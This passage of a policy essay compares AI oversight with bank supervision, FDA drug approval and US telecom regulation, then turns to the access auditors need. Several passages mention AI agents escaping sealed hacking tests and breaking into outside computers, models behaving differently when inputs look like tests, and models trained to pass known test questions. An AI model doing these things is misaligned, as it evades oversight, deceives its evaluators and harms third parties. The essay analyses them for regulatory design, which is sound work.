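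Politicians sometimes push regulators the same way. In January 2006, bank regulators proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many with heavy losses on such loans. As Tarullo explains, almost nobody campaigns for less lending in good times. AI supervisors might have more public support, since most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, but no supervisor has yet tested that support by delaying a product that people want.

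Regulators have several defences against capture:

- The Comptroller's office moves its lead examiners to a different bank every five years.
- Federal law makes senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.
- Regulators examine the same issue at several banks at once, which can show that one team has been too soft.
- Since 1991, an inspector general has had to investigate every bank failure that costs the insurance fund a large sum, including what the supervisors did wrong.

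Rotating supervisory staff between AI developers would be awkward because it would lose some of the knowledge that dedicated teams exist to build, and with five developers there are few places to rotate to. A long ban on joining a developer would reduce temptation, but it would also deter many of the engineers a supervisor needs.

Compulsory reviews after a failure would be much easier to apply to AI. The public knows how examiners handled Silicon Valley Bank because officials had to investigate and publish the results. A law on AI supervision could require an independent report on the supervisor after every serious incident, published by a set deadline.

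None of this protects a supervisor from the politicians it answers to. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop the president from removing FTC commissioners at will. Tarullo expects the same reasoning to apply to the FDIC and the Comptroller, though perhaps not the Federal Reserve. The head of a new AI agency would probably have no protection from removal either, so a president friendly with the developers could tell the agency to go easy on them.

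### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers resemble big banks in the ways that make supervision attractive. They are few, complicated and hard to understand from outside, and they change quickly. A bank can move money from one kind of lending to another within days, and a developer can move computing power from one model to another at least as fast.

The most serious difference is that AI has no agreed measure of safety. Capital ratios are crude, but regulators set them using long records of which loans went bad. An examiner can tell a bank that its capital is too low and show the calculation. Nobody can yet calculate how much monitoring an AI agent needs. Developers would therefore have stronger grounds than banks for Tahyar's complaint about examiners' discretion.

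Without a measure, it would also be hard to tell whether supervision was working. Hirtle and her co-authors could count bad loans, but a count of escaped agents depends partly on how hard a company has looked for them. A supervisor could start by checking narrower facts, such as whether test environments are really offline and how long staff take to act on an alert.

Unlike AI developers, banks also get government support in return for supervision. The government insures their deposits and lends to them in emergencies. Insured depositors have little reason to care whether their bank is reckless, so examiners monitor its risks for them. Someone who supports bank supervision only as a condition of public insurance has no reason to extend it to OpenAI.

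But governments have always had other reasons to supervise banks besides protecting the insurance fund. New York set up a formal examination system in 1829, more than a century before federal deposit insurance. Bank failures also hurt people who never dealt with the bank, and this argument carries over to AI developers, whose agents have already broken into other people's computers. In practice, it matters more that AI developers receive nothing like deposit insurance in return for supervision. A bank can hardly stay in business without deposit insurance, so the threat to withdraw it is powerful. An AI supervisor would have no comparable threat unless a legislature gave it the power to fine developers or restrict their models.

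Experienced researchers at frontier developers can earn many times a government salary. US bank regulators set their own pay scales and don't depend on Congress for their annual budgets, but they still struggle to hire. The FDIC partly blamed unfilled posts and inexperienced staff for its poor supervision of Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. An AI agency would probably need the same freedom to set pay, funded by fees from developers, and would still lose staff to those companies.

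Tarullo suggests that bank supervisors could make up for some of their limits by using AI to search a bank's records for odd patterns that aren't on any checklist. A regulator supervising AI developers could do the same with millions of test transcripts, but it would have to decide whether to rely on a model made by one of the companies it was examining.

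## What does drug regulation teach?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it, and the company has to supply the evidence. People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually mean this premarket approval. The FDA also inspects factories and collects reports of harm, and some of these powers don't depend on approval.

### How the FDA came to demand evidence

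In June 1937, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, recounts that Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

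In 1937, the FDA put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work finding Massengill's Elixir Sulfanilamide, and they and local officials recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. But selling an untested poison as medicine was legal, and the agency could seize the drug only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no case. The FTC would have a similar problem with a dangerous AI experiment that misled no customers.

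A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years. After the deaths, Congress passed it, and President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. The new law required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Kelsey kept asking for better data, restarting the review period each time, until reports arrived from Europe that the drug caused severe birth defects.

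Despite her refusal, about 20,000 US patients took thalidomide in a clinical trial that the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls unregulated. The 1938 law restricted sales but left companies largely free to hand out unapproved drugs for testing. The FDA later linked 17 American births to the drug.

Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and to report serious side effects after approval. Companies could no longer sell a new drug just because the FDA had not objected. The effectiveness rule was an odd response to thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been working on a drug bill before the scandal, and the scandal got it passed. The law also tightened control over experiments on people, which did address what had gone wrong in the United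 States.

### How a drug gets approved

Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, went through the system that grew out of the 1962 law. The main steps are much the same today:

1. Before testing a drug on people, the company sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. The FDA has 30 days to object. An ethics board must also approve the plan.
2. Phase 1 trials look for a safe dose, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials test the drug on up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 trials often involve thousands. The company must report serious, unexpected reactions that it suspects the drug caused within 15 days, or seven if they are fatal or life-threatening.
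3. To sell the drug, the company submits full reports of its trials, including those that went badly, along with manufacturing information and a proposed label. FDA staff can rerun the statistics themselves.
4. After approval, the company must keep reporting harm. It has 15 days to report a serious event that the label doesn't mention, whether or not it thinks the drug was responsible.

The FDA reviewed safety data on about 5,000 patients who had taken Vioxx. It consulted a panel of outside experts in April 1999 and approved the drug in May, after a six-month priority review, according to *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D.* (Kweder, 2004). Kweder was deputy director of the FDA office that reviews new drugs.

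The FDA and a drug company agree in advance on endpoints, the measurements that will show whether a drug works. Merck wanted to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. Serious bleeding is fairly rare, so Merck's early trials used ulcers seen through an endoscope as a substitute. Patients on Vioxx had significantly fewer ulcers than those on ibuprofen, but the trials were not designed to measure heart attacks.

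### The power to inspect

The U.S. Code allows FDA inspectors to enter a factory or warehouse at reasonable times after showing their credentials and a written notice. For prescription drugs, they can examine records and processes as well as equipment. The Code of Federal Regulations confirms that this extends to outside laboratories that a drug maker hires as consultants. A similar rule for AI would cover contractors such as the one whose misunderstanding with Anthropic left hacking tests connected to the internet.

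The U.S. Code exempts financial and pricing data, most sales data, and personnel files (except for staff qualifications) from inspection. It also exempts research data in general, but not the research on new drugs that companies must report to the FDA. An AI law that copied the research exemption without that exception would be nearly useless, because inspectors would find the test transcripts in a developer's research records.

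FDA inspectors who find problems list them on Form 483 at the end of a visit. The company normally has 15 working days to reply. If the FDA isn't satisfied, it can publish a warning letter, refuse to approve drugs that the factory would make, or ask a court to seize products or stop production. Refusing entry is a crime, and since 2012 the law has treated drugs from a factory that blocks an inspection as adulterated, which makes them illegal to sell.

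Executives can be personally liable too. The president of a supermarket chain was convicted and fined $250 over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent the problem and didn't.

Park's company sold groceries. Most food and cosmetics need no FDA approval, but inspectors can enter the factories that make them. Congress could therefore create a right to inspect AI developers without requiring them to get models approved. It might have to provide for warrants, though. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had found only four industries, including mining and gun dealing, so closely regulated that officials could search them without a warrant.

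### What approval missed

Kweder told the Senate that the pre-approval data on Vioxx had shown no increase in heart attacks or strokes. At the same hearing, Graham, a scientist in the FDA's own drug safety office, cited a pre-approval Merck study that had found nearly seven times the normal heart attack risk (Graham, 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). A ratio that large can come from a handful of cases in a small study, so it was a reason to investigate further but hardly proof.

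A stronger warning came in 2000 from VIGOR, a Merck trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 arthritis patients. Eighteen patients on Vioxx had non-fatal heart attacks, against four on naproxen, according to the review *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction*. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The trial could not settle this because it had no placebo group, since taking a placebo would have left patients in pain for months.

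*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), an analysis in *The Lancet*, combined the trials of rofecoxib (Vioxx) that had finished by the end of 2000. Patients on Vioxx had 2.3 times the heart attack risk of those on other treatments, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.22 to 4.33. Naproxen seemed to cut the risk by only about 14%, far too little to explain why patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than those on naproxen in the VIGOR trial. The analysis concluded that Vioxx should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

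Instead, the FDA approved a new label in April 2002 that described the heart risk, though not in the "Warnings" section. According to Graham, doctors kept prescribing the high dose just as often.

Merck withdrew Vioxx (rofecoxib) in September 2004 because of a trial testing whether it prevented bowel polyps. In *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues reported that 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo, or about seven extra events for every 1,000 patients treated for a year. The risk on Vioxx was 1.92 times the risk on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11).

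The gap appeared only after 18 months, so shorter trials might have missed it. But the *Lancet* analysis found little sign that the risk depended on how long a trial lasted. The trials before approval may have included too few patients. Either way, a company can't test a drug on a million people for five years before selling it.

Nobody knows how many people Vioxx harmed. Graham's study of patients at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider, suggested nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He got 88,000 to 139,000 when he used the risks from Merck's two trials. The Pink Sheet's *Merck, FDA Dispute Safety Reviewer's Estimate Of Vioxx-Related Events* reported Merck's chief executive's reply that the data did not allow any estimate. The published version of the Kaiser study, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005),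 put the risk from high doses at 3.58 times that of a rival drug. The confidence interval ran from 1.27 to 10.11, so any national total based on it is very rough.

Graham also said that 30–40% of the people affected had probably died. The same two trials give that claim little support. Together they recorded 37 non-fatal heart attacks on Vioxx and 10 in the comparison groups, but seven deaths from coronary heart disease on each side. Fourteen deaths are too few to rule out a real difference, but they are a poor basis for claiming that tens of thousands of people died.

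### Why the warnings took so long

The FDA relied heavily on doctors and patients to report side effects. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people miss or ignore more than 90% of serious reactions. Voluntary reporting works especially badly when a drug causes a common illness. Doctors will suspect a drug that turns patients bright blue, but they probably won't suspect one when a 74-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack.

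Moslemzadeh and colleagues searched British medical records from 1999 to 2004 to see whether someone could have found the danger of Vioxx sooner. They first compared each patient's use of the drug just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier months. This method showed a clear risk within two years of the drug's launch. A second method, which compared patients with each other, took three years. Over the whole period, the first method put the increase in risk at 83% and the second put it at 18%.

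The researchers also knew what they were looking for. A regulator searching for every possible side effect of every drug would get many false alarms. Still, this kind of search doesn't require a doctor to suspect anything. The nearest equivalent for AI is a search of a developer's logs, which is how Anthropic found the first three of its incidents.

Graham blamed the FDA's structure, because the office that had approved Vioxx also decided whether to act against it, so acting meant admitting a mistake. He said that senior staff had pressed him to soften his conclusions, and that one manager called his study "a scientific rumor" eight days before Merck withdrew the drug. Kweder disagreed and credited the FDA with insisting that Merck's later trials monitor heart risks. Her account helps explain how the polyp trial detected the danger, but not why nobody at the agency had added up the evidence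 from 2000.

Outsiders could check only part of that evidence. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, researchers in 2002 used unpublished VIGOR data from FDA reports to show that the rise in serious heart problems was statistically significant. A later team pooled 30 of Merck's trials, but MDedge reports that they got the data only through lawsuits against the company. Merck called their methods flawed, and the researchers had all consulted for the plaintiffs.

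In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order a company to run new safety studies and change a drug's label, and required the agency to publish more of the reasoning behind its approvals. The FDA still generally has to ask a company to recall a drug, although few refuse.

### The proposals for AI

*Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, would copy the most from the FDA. Its model is the agency's regulation of the riskiest medical devices, such as pacemakers. Developers would have to notify a regulator before large training runs and show that a model was safe before releasing it, with outside auditors checking the evidence. After release, they would have to report incidents and near misses, and withdraw models that proved harmful. High-risk uses would need a second approval.

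The Ada Lovelace Institute conceded that an FDA-style approach might miss a general model's unexpected abilities, because the FDA judges products for narrow purposes. In a later report, the institute found that current tests can't establish on their own whether AI products are safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. That is a serious problem for its proposal, because the regulator would have to rely largely on such tests to approve models.

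In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, proposes applying FDA-style checks mainly to particular uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. It thought that checking a general-purpose model for every possible harm might be impossible, but it wanted at least clear documentation of such models, including their training data. It took no position on whether AI needs a new agency.

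AI Now also wanted developers to prove that their products are useful. This makes sense for a hiring tool, because the applicant who suffers if it doesn't work is not the customer who chose it. It makes less sense for a coding assistant, because a programmer can usually tell whether a program runs, while a patient can't easily tell whether a pill worked or the illness passed by itself.

The most sceptical assessment is *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a major history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell. They define approval regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results, and they doubt that it would suit frontier AI if applied simplistically. Regulators would struggle to define the product, and many companies may have helped make it. Some harms are also too uncertain to assign odds to, as Howell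 complained too. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, but they want governments to learn from other kinds of regulation and improve the tests first.

### Does a model resemble a drug?

One Vioxx tablet was much like another, so results from Merck's trials applied to the tablets that pharmacies sold. But a developer can change an AI model every few weeks, and customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools. Companies might put off security fixes if every change needed approval, but approval would soon mean little if no changes did. The FDA has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. Since 2022, the law has let it approve a plan for future changes along with the product, and the company can then make those changes without applying again. This works because the device has a specific job, such as spotting tumours, and the company can check that the device still does that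 job.

The FDA also approves a drug for a stated use. Doctors can prescribe it for other conditions, but they have medical training and can lose their licences. When a customer gives an AI agent a new task, nobody with comparable training and accountability decides whether the agent is suitable for it.

Drug trials and AI tests differ most in what they can prove. When researchers test something n times and see no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. If none of the 5,000 patients in a trial has a particular reaction, researchers can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,700. AI developers seem better off because they can run a model three million times and, if they see no failures, lower the limit to one in a million.

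But the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. A patient's arteries respond to a drug the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, but a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Customers will also ask the model to do things no tester tried. And AI safety has no agreed endpoint comparable to a count of heart attacks.

Approval would also cause delays. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and register, while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because most of those years go on research and trials. The FDA reviewed Vioxx in six months, but even that would be 40% of the life of a model that lasts 15 months. The essay also warns of an "invisible graveyard" of people who die waiting for useful treatments. Officials are blamed much more often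 for a bad approval than for a slow one, and an AI regulator would face the same pressure.

### Which tools would work

Approval is the part of drug regulation that applies least well to AI. A regulator could reasonably require it for a narrow use with a measurable result, as the FDA does for AI medical devices. For a general-purpose model, officials would be certifying something they don't know how to measure. A release licence would also miss models that a developer uses only internally.

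The rules for human trials are more useful because they apply before a product goes on sale. Regulators could require a developer to file a short plan before testing a model's hacking ability, showing how it had cut the model off from the internet and who could stop the test. Many large drug trials also have an independent safety board that sees the results as they come in. Such a board decided to halt the polyp trial of Vioxx, and Merck announced the drug's withdrawal within days. At OpenAI, the staff who saw the alert of 27 June worked for the company that wanted the test results. An outside board might have made the same mistake, but it would have had less reason to. The rule would have to cover only tests of dangerous abilities, because requiring permission for every experiment would be excessive.

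Rules for reporting harm should also carry over to AI, with some changes. The FDA defines a serious event mostly by its outcome, such as a death or a hospital stay, and a company selling a drug can't avoid reporting one by deciding that something else caused it. California's AI law leaves developers much more room to argue that an incident doesn't qualify. A better rule would list plain facts that trigger a report, such as an agent reaching an outside computer without permission. The experience with Vioxx suggests that a regulator should also search the records itself, and that the officials who search them should not work for whoever cleared the model.

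Inspection is the easiest power to copy from drug regulation. An inspector only has to compare what the company reported with its records and equipment, which requires no theory of what makes a model safe.

Dropping approval, however, would remove a strong incentive to produce evidence. AI Now argues that the FDA gets its evidence because a company can't sell a drug without it, and that the agency's influence falls sharply once the drug is on the market. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski has argued that companies did much of the research into how drugs work only because the FDA required it. An AI regulator that couldn't block releases would need another way to make developers produce evidence. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not be enough. A rule like the one for drug factories might be, since a developer that blocked an inspection could not sell the model until it let the inspectors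 in.

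## What does telecommunications regulation teach?

Telephone regulators get evidence from companies without approving their products. The Communications Act of 1934 gave a new US agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a permanent right to examine telephone companies' records. A year later, Congress ordered the FCC to investigate AT&T, which controlled most of the country's telephones.

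### The investigation of AT&T

AT&T's Bell System included local telephone companies, the main long-distance network and Western Electric, which made their equipment. While drafting the 1934 Act, Congress considered requiring telephone companies to seek competitive bids for equipment. AT&T's president, Walter Gifford, called the idea "revolutionary". According to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC and AT&T Regulation*, Congress passed the Act quickly by leaving the hardest questions for the FCC to investigate.

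On 15 March 1935, President Roosevelt signed the resolution ordering the AT&T investigation, with a budget of $750,000 (Roosevelt, *White House Statement on the American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, 1935). Congress later doubled this to $1.5 million.

The resolution, printed in the broadcasters' trade association bulletin, NAB (1935), let investigators see and copy any of the companies' records on demand, including records held by others. They could also compel testimony and sworn answers, and hire engineers and accountants outside the usual civil-service rules. The FTC has no comparable right to go through an AI developer's files in a consumer case.

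Paul Walker, the commissioner in charge, focused on Western Electric. Regulators generally let a telephone company cover its costs and earn a fair return on its investment. Suppose Western Electric made a switchboard for $100 and sold it to a local Bell company for $150. AT&T would make $50 on the sale. If regulators allowed the local company a 6% return, its customers would also pay a return of $9 a year on the switchboard instead of $6. A state regulator could see the $150 price in the local company's books, but had great trouble finding out what the switchboard cost to make.

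In April 1938 the FCC sent Congress Walker's 1,100-page proposed report, which the commissioners had not yet adopted. According to *Time*, Walker concluded that Bell companies paid Western Electric too much and that telephone rates could fall by 25% without reducing Bell's net earnings. He wanted the FCC to regulate Western Electric as a public utility.

Gifford complained that the investigation had been "one-sided from start to finish". Walker had not let AT&T cross-examine witnesses or call its own, and Gifford said the FCC had also kept AT&T's written corrections out of the record. AT&T published a rebuttal and lobbied the other commissioners. In June 1939 they unanimously adopted a milder final report, *Investigation of telephone industry in United States* (1939). It led to no legislation, and the Second World War soon drew attention away from it.

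### The lawsuit and the settlement

Holmes Baldridge, the investigation's chief counsel, later joined the Justice Department's antitrust division. The department built on the FCC's findings, according to *Regulation of and Monopolization in Telecom and Media Markets*. In January 1949 it sued AT&T for monopolising telephone equipment and asked the court to make the company sell Western Electric. Baldridge later told Congress that the complaint had been largely his personal project.

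AT&T turned to the Defense Department for help. Judge Harold Greene recounts in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* that the defence secretary sent the attorney general a letter, which AT&T had drafted, saying that splitting off Western Electric would harm vital defence projects.

The Justice Department also asked the FCC for advice in 1955. History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* (the title should say Western Electric) describes a draft reply by Bernard Strassburg, an FCC lawyer. He admitted that the FCC did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would make them, and that the FCC's powers depended on its resources. The commissioners deleted both points. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, the FCC told the department that AT&T did not need to sell Western Electric.

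Sixteen years after finishing a $1.5 million investigation, the FCC could not answer one of the investigation's main questions. It had warned Congress in its *Fifth Annual Report* (1940) that it needed money and staff to keep the investigation's material up to date.

AT&T and the Justice Department settled in January 1956, almost 21 years after Roosevelt signed the resolution. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its patents and stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications. The judgment, reprinted in *Western Electric*, also ordered Western Electric to keep accounts showing what its equipment cost to make. The FCC's first recommendation in 1939 had also concerned these costs.

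The case ended before any witness testified, as the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey noted in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981), so no court decided whether Walker was right about Western Electric's prices. A California investigation had found them 45% below the average charged by independent manufacturers. That finding doesn't clear AT&T, because Western Electric's much larger scale could have let it undercut its rivals while still overcharging Bell's customers.

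The FCC credited its investigation with saving telephone customers about $30 million by 1939, or 20 times what it cost. The agency was asking for a bigger budget at the time, and better technology might have lowered prices anyway. But even if the investigation caused only a tenth of those savings, it saved customers twice what it cost.

The settlement also had benefits. The economist Martin Watzinger and his co-authors found that free access to Bell's existing patents increased innovation for years, but only outside telecommunications, the industry the government had focused on. Within that industry, AT&T could still shut out competitors. The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984.

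An investigation of AI developers at this pace would be too slow to deal with a dangerous model, since its final report would take more than four years. It could still preserve evidence that companies might otherwise delete, and train officials to use it. Baldridge and the files he helped collect had more influence than the FCC's recommendations.

### The permanent powers

The Communications Act also gave the FCC information powers that did not end with the AT&T investigation:

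- Section 218 lets it inquire into how a carrier runs its business, and get information from the carrier's parent companies and subsidiaries.
- Section 219 lets it require annual reports under oath, as well as special reports.
- Section 220 lets it decide how carriers keep their accounts, and inspect those accounts at any time. If the FCC questions an entry, the carrier has to justify it.
- Section 403 lets it open an inquiry on its own motion, without waiting for a complaint.

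Sections 218 to 220 apply to common carriers, businesses that must serve all customers on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Congress took the model from railway law, which rested on the idea that some businesses are "affected with a public interest". A regulator can't judge whether a price is reasonable without knowing the company's costs, or whether a company favours some customers without seeing what the others pay. Most telephone users also had no other company to switch to. As competition grew, the FCC dropped many of its accounting rules.

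The accounting power is most worth adapting for AI. Carriers had to record their costs in the same way so that officials could compare costs across companies. A regulator could likewise require AI developers to keep a standard record of every dangerous test, listing each connection to an outside computer, each alert, and how long staff took to respond. The power to question affiliates would also be useful, because some developers rent computing capacity from cloud companies that own part of them.

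But these powers are of little use without staff. In 1938 the FCC had only one accounting office outside its headquarters, according to its *Fourth Annual Report* (1939). The next year, it completed general examinations of just three carriers. It complained that without direct access to companies' records, it had to rely on their replies to its questionnaires. The EU's AI Office, with 38 safety staff, is in a similar position.

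### Outage reports

Since the early 1990s, the FCC has required telephone companies to report serious network failures. It extended the duty to wireless and satellite companies in *Disruptions to Communications* (2004). The industry had proposed a voluntary scheme instead, but the FCC found no persuasive evidence that every company would join it or report fully.

Under the general trigger, a company must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and totals at least 900,000 user-minutes. User-minutes are the length of the outage in minutes multiplied by the number of users it might affect.

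| Outage | User-minutes | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, 30,000 users | 900,000 | Yes |
| 3 hours, 4,000 users | 720,000 | No |
| 15 hours, 1,000 users | 900,000 | Yes |
| 20 minutes, 1 million users | 20 million | No, because it is too short |

The FCC measures an outage by the number of people it might have affected, so an outage at three in the morning counts as much as one at noon. It rejected a proposal to count blocked calls, because that count would have missed people who weren't trying to use the telephone at the time. Some failures affecting emergency calls or major airports are reportable no matter how few users they affect.

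Under *47 C.F.R. § 4.9*, most providers must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering a reportable outage, then file an initial report within 72 hours of discovery and a final report within 30 days of discovery. A company can therefore report an outage before it knows the cause.

User-minutes would be a poor measure of danger from AI. A half-hour ChatGPT outage affecting 30,000 people would total 900,000 user-minutes, while an agent's ten minutes inside one hospital's records might total 10. The FCC's special triggers are a better guide. An AI regulator could make any break-in at a hospital or power grid reportable, however small.

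The telephone deadlines would also have helped in the summer of 2026 if the law had treated agents getting out of a sealed test as reportable. If OpenAI had discovered the escape from the alert of 27 June, it would have had to notify officials that day and send an initial report by 30 June, weeks before the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI's staff had decided that the test did not need to stop, so a reporting rule would have helped only if it required them to report the alert anyway.

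The FCC treats outage reports as confidential because they could show an attacker where networks are weak. It shares them with the Department of Homeland Security. FCC staff also use them to advise the industry committees that develop recommended practices, so companies get something in return for reporting their failures.

But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to study failures. Telephone companies' outage reports used to be public, and in the 1990s the computer scientist Richard Kuhn analysed two years of them. He found that overloads caused only a small share of outages but nearly half of the lost service. Now that the reports are confidential, nobody outside the government and the industry could easily repeat his study. An AI regulator could keep reports confidential while an attacker might use them, then publish versions without the sensitive details.

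Reporting also takes time from people trying to fix the problem. The FCC suspends ordinary outage reporting for companies that are filing daily disaster reports. In May 2026 the FCC (2026) also stopped requiring companies to file a final disaster report, according to TLP's *FCC Publishes Report and Order to Modernize DIRS in Federal Register* (2026).

### Britain's security inspections

The UK's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets officials check a network before anything goes wrong. The government introduced it after a review found weak security in the industry, amid concern about equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Providers of public networks must find and reduce security risks, and tell Ofcom about significant breaches.

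Ofcom can order a provider to test its network, including with the methods a real attacker might use. It can also interview staff, enter business premises and watch operations. The maximum fine for breaking the main security duties is 10% of relevant turnover, or £100,000 a day if the failure continues. A government code of practice gives detailed guidance and sets more demanding expectations for the largest companies.

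This is a better model for AI than anything in American telephone law. With similar powers, an inspector could order a simulated attack on an AI developer to see whether an outsider could steal a model's weights. The Act doesn't give Ofcom that power over OpenAI or Anthropic as AI developers, because it covers only public communications networks and services. Parliament would have to extend the Act or pass a similar one.

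### Treating AI as a utility

Some scholars want to apply parts of utility law to AI companies, but mainly for economic reasons. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman worry that a few companies dominate chips, cloud computing and the most capable models. Their proposed remedies include requiring companies to treat customers equally and preventing a company that controls one of these markets from using it to favour its own products in another.

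Others worry that platforms will exclude people. In 2021 Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that legislators might treat some digital platforms as common carriers, which would limit the platforms' power to turn users away. He was writing about social media, but someone who thinks chatbots discriminate against people with their political views could make the same argument about AI.

Rules on prices and access address market power. They would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI could charge every customer the same fair price and still run a badly contained test. A duty to serve everyone might even make AI more dangerous. Developers ban people who use their models for hacking and sometimes give a powerful model only to a few trusted partners. Common-carrier law allows reasonable refusals, but developers would have to defend these decisions to a regulator or a court.

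Regulators might have to judge safety claims themselves, because a company can use safety as an excuse to keep competitors out. AT&T once banned the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece for privacy, partly on the grounds that it distorted speech. The FCC sided with AT&T until a federal appeals court overruled it. The FCC later set up a registration programme with technical standards for telephones, so AT&T no longer decided which ones were safe to connect. An agency enforcing access to AI models would similarly need its own safety experts.

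The economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek give the best argument linking market power to safety. They argue that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply the market more cheaply than several. Customers would then have little power to punish a careless developer, so Vipra and Korinek say regulators should set standards for safety and reliability. But a legislature could impose those standards without making any developer a common carrier, and customers can still choose between several frontier developers.

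### The risk of depending on a label

The FCC has had trouble with legal categories since its earliest years. In 1938 it was still working out which telephone companies the full Communications Act covered, and the Rochester Telephone Corporation had gone to court to escape most of the Act. Rochester lost, but internet providers later had much more success.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes "telecommunications services", which the FCC can regulate as common carriers, from "information services", which it can't. The dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow lawful traffic, came to depend on which category broadband belonged to.

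The FCC adopted net neutrality rules in 2010 while still classifying broadband as an information service. In 2014 an appeals court struck down the bans on blocking and discrimination because they treated internet providers as common carriers, but it left a disclosure rule in place. The FCC changed broadband's classification in 2015, and the same court upheld the change. The agency reversed that change in 2017 under new leadership and restored it in 2024.

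On 2 January 2025, a different appeals court ruled that broadband is an information service and threw out the 2024 rules. Earlier courts had deferred to the FCC's reading of an ambiguous law, but the Supreme Court had ended that practice six months before.

The FCC had said that the new classification would help it monitor internet outages as well as prevent blocking and discrimination. When internet providers won the ruling on common carriage, the FCC lost that legal basis for collecting safety information too.

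An AI regime that depended on classifying developers as common carriers would be even more fragile. The 1996 Act defines telecommunications as sending information that the user chooses "without change in the form or content". A chatbot doesn't fit that definition because it writes a new answer. In December 2025 President Trump nevertheless directed the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The agency has no obvious authority to enforce one.

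Congress could avoid the problem by writing the duty to report into a statute and defining the companies covered by facts such as computing power and revenue, as California does. Developers could still dispute whether they had crossed a threshold, but a court wouldn't have to decide whether an AI model is a kind of telephone service.

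## What access does an investigator need to check a developer's safety claims?

Some safety claims are much easier to check than others. If a company says it tested a model's hacking ability before release, an investigator can ask for the dated results. But if it says its staff would notice a model secretly working against them, documents can't settle the question, and somebody has to test the monitoring. Most of the legal powers that officials used in 2026 produce documents and written answers, which can show whether a test took place but are much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

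### Is it enough to question the model?

For years, outside testers mostly sent a model prompts and studied its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explained why this "black-box" access falls short in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. They can't tell whether the model itself is safe or a filter is catching its bad answers. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

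Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have "white-box" access to the model's weights and internal calculations, including the ability to retrain it. They also wanted "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, source code and the company's own test results. Neither kind of access can replace the other. An auditor with only the weights can retrain a model to look for hidden abilities, but can't judge how the company tested it.

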